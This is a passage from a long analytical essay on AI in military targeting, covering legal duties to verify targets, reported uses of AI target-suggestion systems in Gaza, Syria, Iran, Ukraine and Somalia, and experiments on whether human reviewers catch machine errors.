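The ICRC's commentary on the treaty is stricter than any of these. It says that an attacker with even slight doubt must seek more information, a standard many military lawyers consider unrealistic.

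A programmer who wants a machine to apply one of these standards usually has to choose a number. Suppose a machine correctly gives each of 100 people a 60% chance of being a fighter. Norway's standard, taken literally, would allow an army to attack all of them, and about 40 of the dead would be civilians. The 90% minimum from the previous section's example would rule out attacking any of them.

Sari argues against any fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military value of the attack and the harm a mistake would cause. Weaker evidence might justify attacking a crew about to fire a rocket into a city than would justify attacking a man who may once have carried a message. A machine could adjust its threshold this way, but only after someone had decided how to weigh the harms.

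Sari also thinks a machine can comply with the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence score is below a threshold. The question is then whether the people who programmed it chose a reasonable threshold. This argument is persuasive if the score is an accurate probability. But a machine given a wrong estimate of how many fighters used the ridge in Kunar could have produced a high enough score to approve that attack too.

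### Four parts of checking a target

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, and British military guidance extends it to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Sari divides it into four parts, which the hillside can illustrate:

1. **Gathering information.** The spotter watches the truck and asks headquarters what it knows.
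2. **Assessing reliability.** He considers whether the report of a launcher is recent, whether its source is credible and whether the launcher could be a decoy.
3. **Legal characterisation.** Someone decides that the launcher is a military objective and that no other rule protects it.
4. **Individuation.** The sniper establishes that the truck in his sights is the one the others have checked.

The first part failed in Uruzgan, where word of the children never reached the troops, and the second failed near Basra, where the pilots explained away the orange panels. Better object recognition might not have prevented either attack.

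People make the legal judgement before launching the radar-hunting Harpy. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and set how closely a signal must match one. The weapon then carries out most of the remaining steps, including detecting signals and checking for a match. This division of tasks works fairly well because the signal the weapon detects is closely tied to what makes the radar a lawful target.

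Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise targets through a camera. In normal use, a person assigns each bomb a target. Sari imagines sending a similar weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions nobody knows. It would classify the vehicles it found, rank them and follow the chosen vehicle until impact.

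This weapon would have to do more of the checking itself, with weaker evidence. It would recognise vehicles by how it had learned they look, but a vehicle's appearance can differ from its military role. The wooden launchers in Ukraine, for example, looked like real ones. If the weapon also adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it might start attacking kinds of vehicle that no person had characterised as lawful targets.

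A language model might help with legal characterisation, because it can read both the rules and a description of the facts. The best model in the earlier test on Colombian law did well. But a model that applies the law correctly can still approve an unlawful attack if someone gives it the wrong facts. A useful test for targeting would therefore include unreliable reports and missing facts, and score the model on when it requests more information.

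### Can anyone finish the check before launch?

The ICRC maintains that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects its target without further human action, so people must make that judgement before they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, much as some treaty rules on mines apply when soldiers lay them. Commanders must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, for as long as the weapon is active and throughout its search area. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee.

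That promise is realistic only if commanders tightly limit the weapon's targets, search area and operating time. The ICRC therefore wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

Sari argues that nobody can complete the check when the commander activates the weapon, because the duty concerns the particular person or object that the weapon will hit, and the weapon hasn't found it yet. The commander may know that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but not whether the vehicle that the sensor later detects will be a launcher or a lorry.

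Court decisions and military manuals support the focus on particular targets. When an international tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges required more than an assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none. Danish and Norwegian manuals say that a target on an approved list must still be checked, and that the information about it must stay current until the attack.

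Sari concludes that the ICRC's position leads to a dilemma. If only people may make the legal determinations, and one of these cannot be made until the weapon has found its target, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. The alternative is to let machines perform part of the check. Sari finds nothing in the treaty that forbids this, provided the machine does it well enough. If a person could check more reliably and in time, the duty to do everything feasible still requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. It does not if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage and the machine can meet the required standard.

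The ICRC has a reasonable reply in simple settings. Suppose a navy sends a weapon into waters where the only large metal objects below the surface are enemy submarines. The commander can judge in advance that anything the weapon finds will be a lawful target, so little is left for the machine to decide. Over a town, the commander can't know this, so the machine's classification determines whether the weapon hits a rocket crew or a civilian. Sari's account describes that situation more accurately, but it doesn't show that any existing machine is good enough to handle it.

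The rule on proportionality creates a similar difficulty. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a launcher might be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a full school. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, such as using a smaller weapon or, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, attacking the target that endangers civilians least. Nobody can fully assess proportionality or precautions without knowing which target the weapon has found and what is around it.

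Sari sees three ways to handle the problem:

- The weapon can send what it has found to a person, which is slow.
- It can make the assessment itself, which nearly everyone agrees that current systems cannot do well.
- It can break off whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk, which sharply limits its military use.

The third option is the safest for people nearby, but a rocket crew could defeat the weapon by parking next to a house.

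Heller agrees that machines would struggle with proportionality in some settings, but doubts that soldiers are any better at it. There is no common unit for comparing damage to vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of a tank and its four soldiers. People also have to judge in advance. A cruise missile fired from a ship can take 15 minutes to arrive, and a street can fill with people in that time. Software could help by estimating how many people an explosion would harm. Someone would still have to decide how many civilian deaths a given military advantage could justify, and people disagree about that even when they have the same estimate.

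### The girl with the goats

In Afghanistan, Scharre encountered a girl whom he thinks it would have been lawful but wrong to shoot. His US Army Ranger sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistan border at night to watch for Taliban fighters. When the sun rose, they found that they had little cover and that people in a nearby village had noticed them. The girl, who was about five or six, came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around the team, watching them as they watched her. They heard a radio chirping and later realised that she had been reporting on them.

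The girl left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to withdraw. When the men later discussed what they would do in a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting the girl. They thought they might stop the person and search for a radio, so they would know at once whether someone had given away their position.

Scharre thinks the law would have allowed killing the girl, because it sets no minimum age and she was taking part in hostilities by scouting for the enemy. He is equally clear that killing her would have been wrong, because she was too young to know better and someone had pressed her into scouting. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

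The legal claim is plausible but not certain. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation, which Heller discusses, says that even young children can lose their protection, and that the purpose of the act generally matters, whatever the person's state of mind. But Scharre says the team realised only later that the girl was using the radio. While she was circling them, she might have been a curious child with some goats, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. A machine that applied this presumption properly might not have fired.

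Even if the shot would have been lawful, Scharre's conclusion about the machine doesn't follow. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so a machine that never fired at anyone would comply with these rules. Scharre's machine would have killed the girl only if someone had also instructed it to attack everyone it lawfully could. Armed forces often give their troops narrower orders. NATO's Restricted Target List, for example, covers valid military targets that commanders have put under special restrictions.

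A programmer could tell the machine to hold fire on anyone who looks younger than fifteen. That might have saved this girl, if the machine could tell a child from a crouching adult. The rule would also protect a fourteen-year-old about to fire a rocket at a hospital. The programmer could make an exception for immediate threats to life, but would then have to decide whether a radio call that brings fighters within the hour counts as one. An enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to send more children.

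The snipers saw the girl with goats clearly and knew she might endanger them, but they never considered shooting her, and they didn't need a rule that foresaw her case. This is probably the best example for the sniper argument, because it suggests that people rule out some actions on moral grounds before they start to deliberate. But one team's restraint doesn't show how reliable people are. The soldiers in Kunar might also have refused to shoot at children, but they approved an attack on girls whom they had mistaken for men.

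Since Scharre gave the talk in 2018, language models have become able to respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, and it would be surprising if a leading one recommended shooting a five-year-old. It is harder to know whether a model would show the same restraint if it had only a blurred figure and a radio signal to go on, or if an enemy were trying to exploit that restraint.

Heller warns that mercy can also get people killed. He retells a Second World War story in which British soldiers at Anzio spotted a German enjoying a beautiful spring day, unaware that he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him, and their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. His warning applies less to Scharre's case. The village already knew about the snipers, so shooting the girl would probably have gained the snipers little,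 and she was a small child, not a soldier who might return to fight.

### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 reply to his critics, Heller argues that an autonomous weapon should be judged against real soldiers in the same setting, a standard he calls "strictly relational". Under this standard, a state may use the weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state proves that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may soon meet it in some air and sea combat, but that in close fighting in a crowded city this may take decades or never happen.

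Heller would also rather people made the important decisions before the battle, when they choose the kinds of target and certify that the weapon can handle the mission. They have the advantage of being less likely to be exhausted, frightened or angry then, but they also know less about the situations the weapon will encounter. Someone certifying a weapon at a desk might never think of a child who scouts for the enemy while minding goats.

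Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, object to comparing soldiers with machines in this way. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they argue that the law of war developed around human beings, with all their faults, and assumes that whoever kills can understand what killing means. In their view, scoring soldiers and machines on the same technical scale ignores this and favours the machine from the start. They also deny that programming a weapon, without knowing exactly what it will do, is the same as deciding in the moment to kill someone. Finally, they think Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines, although real ones are likely to have incomplete and poor-quality data.

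Heller answers that these are different kinds of objection. His standard already rules out machines that perform badly. Critics who would reject a machine even when it caused fewer civilian deaths need to explain why the additional deaths from not using it are acceptable. He adds that soldiers also have incomplete data, because training can't prepare them for every situation and no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of being killed.

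Some opponents reject such machines however well they perform. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, philosophers sympathetic to this kind of objection, accept that cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh it. An opponent who still rejected the machines in that case would have to accept 9,000 extra deaths. Allowing exceptions requires something like Heller's comparison to find out when they apply.

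That comparison is difficult because, as another critic, Marta Bo, points out, it needs statistics on human targeting errors, which are often missing. Heller cites psychological experiments and data on how accurately soldiers shoot, but a soldier can hit what he aims at and still have chosen the wrong person. Since Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, the missing statistics count against the weapon. By his standard, a government could probably defend using a machine against incoming missiles today, but would find it very hard to defend one that picked out fighters in a town.

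Comparing error rates also leaves out how often an army would use the machine. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 2% of attacks and a machine does so in 1%. If the machine makes attacks so easy that the army carries out 10,000 instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 20 to 100, even though the machine passes Heller's test in every attack. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that by reducing casualties they could make it easier for democracies to go to war.

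## What happened when AI systems proposed targets in war?

Since late 2017, the United States, Israel and Ukraine have used AI in war to find or suggest targets. These wars have produced very few of the figures needed for Heller's comparison between machines and soldiers. According to every official account, a person still approved each attack, so the wars mainly show what happens when machines take over part of the search and people check the results.

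### Gaza: buildings and men

The Israeli air force ran out of targets during the 2014 war in Gaza, and in 2019 the military set up a division to find more. The division uses a system called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. It compares the features of new data with those of examples analysts have already labelled, then recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Its suggestions include rocket launchers, command posts and the homes of suspected militants. The military hasn't said exactly what data the system uses.

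Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day during the war of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. A lecturer told the American broadcaster NPR that 20 officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By that estimate the Gospel would be 50 to 120 times faster, while Kohavi's figures imply an increase of more than 700 times. NPR reported that the Gospel supplied only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war. Kohavi was probably counting everything the division produced, including the work of its hundreds of officers and soldiers.

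In the war that began in October 2023, the division had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November, and Israel had struck more than 22,000 by December. Nobody outside the military knows how many of these targets the Gospel suggested. After targets were chosen, a program called Fire Factory assigned them to aircraft and calculated bomb loads, which cut attack planning from hours to minutes. A senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that another algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and gave a green, yellow or red signal.

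None of this shows how often the Gospel was right. A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system had data on targets but none on what wasn't a target, because analysts had thrown away the material they examined and rejected. Without that material, engineers couldn't teach the system what a harmless building looks like or measure how often it raised false alarms. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed the problem.

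Lavender lists people. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. The two publications shared the testimony with The Guardian in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender processed large amounts of data to pick out men who resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it listed as many as 37,000. The military approved it for wide use after a check on a sample of names found that 90% were correct.

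If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were not militants. But 90% is the share of sampled men whom the checkers judged to be militants, and the reports don't establish how they decided. The figure also doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human" apart from giving approval. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work, compared with more than 18 years at an hour each. Another officer defended the shortcut, arguing that an army at war can't investigate every junior militant thoroughly and has to accept some errors.

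The way the military attacked made those errors especially dangerous. Sources said it preferred to attack low-ranking suspects at home, using a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" to learn when they had returned. It often used unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house. An attack could therefore kill an entire family, whether or not the suspect had been correctly identified.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers then revise proposed targets in a "target room", and only a commander can order an attack.

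Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice, because a tired officer can spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination that a directive requires. But the military and the six officers also disagree about whether the software itself judged who was a militant, and outsiders can't settle that without the records.

If the officers are right, the machine narrowed a population of more than two million to a list, a task that the sniper argument assigns to human perception, and people decided only about the names on it. Nobody can say whether this produced more mistakes than the old method. According to The Guardian's sources, officers in earlier wars discussed each person and a legal adviser signed off, but no one has published an error rate for those decisions. The targets also differed. Israel had previously reserved attacks on family homes for a small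 number of senior commanders, who are better known and presumably easier to identify than junior fighters.

Israeli drones also carry software that does work closer to the spotter's. Haaretz reported in 2026, based on internal documents, that Hermes drones over Gaza used a system called Server in the Sky to detect and classify targets in live video and work out which commanders or troops to alert. An army would be unlikely to install such software across a fleet if it were too slow to be useful, so this is further evidence against step 4 of the sniper argument.

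### What Maven saw in Barisha

Project Maven's software was finding targets for American forces years before the war with Iran. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. Based on that detection, the commander at the scene ordered helicopters to fire on the vehicle.

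NPR later interviewed a farm worker, Barakat, who said he had been in the vehicle with two friends, going home after a day's work at an olive press. The helicopters killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but the commander was then wrong about who was inside. A machine that improves detection without improving identification gives people more opportunities to attack someone like Barakat, whom they would otherwise never have noticed.

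The Pentagon has connected Maven with specific strikes at least once. After American attacks in Iraq in 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East), said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls him the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI. He may have been near a target that the software had classified correctly, so his death doesn't show that it misclassified him as a fighter.

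### A thousand targets in a day

By 2026 Maven had become a much larger system. When the United States began its war on Iran on 28 February, it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it also worked out which American unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested directions of attack and weapons. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral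 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strikes.

The role of language models is much less clear. Several outlets report that Maven includes Claude, the model made by Anthropic, but they describe its job differently:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents.
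- Futurism, citing New York Times sources, has it helping to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers.
- Livingstone adds that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.
- The Decoder credits it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

A program that summarises documents does the work of a research assistant, while one that suggests 1,000 targets does most of the selection. The claim that the software suggested 1,000 targets is the weakest of these descriptions, because the Americans hit the same number and the claim may confuse what they attacked with what the software proposed. According to Livingstone's account of the same day, Maven generated "hundreds of strike coordinates", but people may have chosen the targets at those coordinates long before.

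Albergotti's sources also say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets such as bases usually come from lists people have compiled over decades, which fits RUSI's explanation of the campaign's speed. Maven probably saved the most time in the later stages, such as matching weapons to targets, where software also did well in the Air Force's DASH trials. The public evidence doesn't show how many of the thousand targets a machine found first.

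### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while children were in class. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

The physical evidence points to a Tomahawk cruise missile. According to Just Security, experts matched fragments to that weapon, a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring naval base the same day, and no country in the war other than the United States is known to use them. In May Admiral Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

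The school building had once belonged to the base, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps runs. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up at some point between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

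Even so, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who spoke to The New York Times in March. Human Rights Watch (2026) relays a finding that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the coordinates, and KTNV reports a similar account from a person familiar with the inquiry.

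The full inquiry remains secret. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but in July a Defense Department official said the investigation was still under way. Commanders had also not ordered the final stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told CNN that the investigation had replaced that stage, and that the failures went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Congress was pressing for publication, but the administration had released nothing by mid-September.

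Two independent investigations supply some of the missing information. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources, human rights reports and interviews. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* summarises the conclusions published in September by a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council commissioned. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report and criticised the council.

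The UN finding that the strike hit its intended building means that the error was in target selection, not aim, and an outdated label would produce that kind of error. Outdated data is also well supported as a cause by several leaks about the official inquiry and by satellite images that anyone can check, although the Pentagon hasn't publicly confirmed it.

Reports about why nobody corrected the label rest on fewer sources. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, summarising the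 Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, which didn't get through because the systems weren't connected. If both reports are accurate, the analyst and the platform had each flagged a problem before the attack.

The three theories about the part AI played are all conjecture. One is that an AI system chose the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but no public evidence shows that it did. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists. They spoke less than three weeks after the attack, before investigators had submitted their findings, but later reports about old labels and the 2019 note support their account.

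A more plausible theory is that AI contributed by speeding everything up. Software that can plan a thousand attacks in a day creates demand for a thousand targets, and commanders in a hurry may approve them without checking whether the intelligence is out of date. But commanders wanted to overwhelm enemies on the first day long before AI, and they could have rushed through a paper list too. Only the inquiry or the officers involved could provide evidence that the software created the pressure to hurry.

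Albergotti argues almost the opposite, that AI would probably not have made this mistake. That depends on what someone asked it to do. A program that read only the targeting database would have repeated the wrong label, but one that compared old and new satellite images or searched the web might well have found the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested a computer comparison of images, but nobody has said publicly whether they did. People could also have looked the school up themselves. Searching for five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, about a day's work for ten analysts.

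The sniper argument fits Minab badly, because people narrowed down the targets there and made a mistake. The base was a fixed target that analysts had probably listed years earlier, and the missile flew to coordinates, so nobody had to look at the building on the morning of the attack. The error came from the kind of search described at the start, through records that were once correct but had gone out of date. In Sari's terms, the failure was in assessing whether information was reliable.

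The error rate can't be calculated as one school in 1,000 targets, or 0.1%, because the public doesn't know how many of the other targets were also mistakes. The UN mission found that a second strike that day, on a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd, killed 22 civilians, and it considers the strike a possible war crime. Central Command denies responsibility for it.

### Ukraine: fewer than half the targets

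Ukrainian drone makers use machine target recognition in a more limited way. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, whose semi-autonomous drones operate on the front line. He told Livingstone that the software can pick out targets, but an operator must always command the final strike, so that civilians don't get hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company she spoke to also leaves the final decision to a person.

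Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to do better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. He has a commercial reason to give a higher figure, which is partly why his estimate is believable, but it isn't a measurement. He didn't say how often the software flags the wrong thing, or how many of the same hidden vehicles a human pilot would find.

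The operator of such a drone can normally see the target just before the attack, unlike an officer reading a file on a suspected militant or a planner approving coordinates for a cruise missile. Having a person decide just before impact makes it easier to notice a child in the road, provided the video link works. It also limits how many attacks one person can carry out, and Matviyuk wants to reduce the human role over time.

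Targeting software can be wrong without warning its operator. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data. The program is old, but a weapon that used such scores to decide when to hold fire would almost never have held fire. A confidence threshold like the one Sari proposes is therefore useful only if testers have checked the scores in conditions like those at the front.

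### Before and after in Somalia

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compares American strikes in the two years before and after, using records kept by Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

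| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

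The higher rate per strike is weak evidence against Maven. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over thirty in the second, so few that chance alone could easily explain the difference in rates. The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, troops there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that requirement and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have increased the number of strikes and the risk to civilians in each, even without AI.

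Shabibi is right on the narrower point that the figures contain no sign that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the quoted answer includes no figures on civilian harm or mistaken identity. The claim may be true of the current system, which is far more capable than the one troops used in Somalia. The first Maven models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%.

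Records from the wars in which armies have automated part of the search for targets show that machines can produce targets far faster than people did, and that armies then attack more of them. But the records don't show whether each attack became more or less likely to hit the wrong person. The US keeps secret which of its strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven. In Gaza, the rules about whom to attack changed as Lavender came into wide use, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

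An armed force could make a fairer comparison privately. It could take old cases in which it later learned the truth, hide the outcomes, and give the same evidence to analysts working alone, to the software, and to analysts using the software. It could also record which real strikes used AI, then compare the number of wrong targets per strike with and without it, under the same rules of engagement. The US military now has fewer people to do this counting. According to a Politico report that Livingstone cites, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's main centre for protecting civilians by about 90% early in 2026, and cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant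 to speed up the work.

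## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces that use AI to propose targets say that a person approves every attack. This protects people only if the reviewer rejects many of the wrong proposals, and no army has published figures on how often its reviewers do this. The best evidence comes from experiments and from investigations of two American missile launches in 2003. People often accept bad advice from a machine, especially when they have no other information. In one recent experiment, future army officers accepted bad advice less often than civilians did, and some ways of organising a review seem to help.

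### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software identifies a flatbed truck as carrying a rocket launcher, and an officer at headquarters reviews the result. To catch a mistake, the officer needs information that the software didn't use, such as a radio report from a spotter. If he has only the picture that the software misread, he may well misread it too. He also needs time to look, enough skill to tell a launch rail from drainpipes, and the freedom to refuse. If his commander expects 100 approvals by noon, he may approve the target despite his doubts.

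Even a mediocre reviewer can be useful. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 900 are real, its precision is 90%. A reviewer who refuses half of the wrong proposals and a tenth of the right ones leaves 810 real targets and 50 mistakes, which raises precision to 94%. A reviewer who refuses a tenth of the proposals at random leaves precision at 90%. So an army that reports only how many proposals its officers refused has not shown that they caught any mistakes.

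### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who had almost nothing to check the machine against. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

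The first experiment tested 135 people in a laboratory. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. The second tested 423 people online. They reversed their answer in 67% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's human appearance explains little of this, because a machine that showed its answer in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

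Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than these figures suggest. Participants rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Someone who is nearly guessing should often defer to a more capable partner. They were wrong to believe the robot was capable, but nobody told them after each round who had been right.

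The experiments are therefore good evidence about a reviewer without independent information, but weaker evidence about an officer who can look at the picture again. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police. It is slightly reassuring that people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they were somewhat reluctant to kill on the robot's advice.

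### Cadets and civilians

In another experiment, participants could check the machine's advice for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, the experimenters then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random and said it came from either an AI program or a human analyst.

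People who knew least about AI switched their answer after advice from the program about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Because the advice was often right, these figures measure how much people relied on the program, not how often it misled them. Many participants also lacked the skill to check the advice. In practice rounds without a time limit, the average participant identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

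In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where every feature needed for a correct answer was visible, the researchers estimate that when the program was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

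This is the best evidence so far that military reviewers can resist bad advice from a machine, but it doesn't prove that their training was the reason. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had learned from chatbots that AI makes mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a target when the software raises no alert. In the Airwars story, the reviewer would miss a launcher at a thirteenth site because the software hadn't flagged it.

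Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the program in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates how much good advice they lost by being cautious. The cadets completed about 1,180 of the easier rounds and had the program's advice in 44% of them, or roughly 520. The paper's count covers about the same number, 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet already agreed with the program. Keeping the same answer in those rounds isn't a rejection.

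Rejecting a machine's correct advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Yellow boxes in a rifle sight

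Canadian researchers have tested a task much closer to the sniper's. In their simulator, which Motherboard described, a soldier stands among screens showing a battlefield and looks through the sight of a modified rifle. Yellow boxes mark the figures that software has detected as possible targets. The soldier must then decide who each figure is and whether to shoot.

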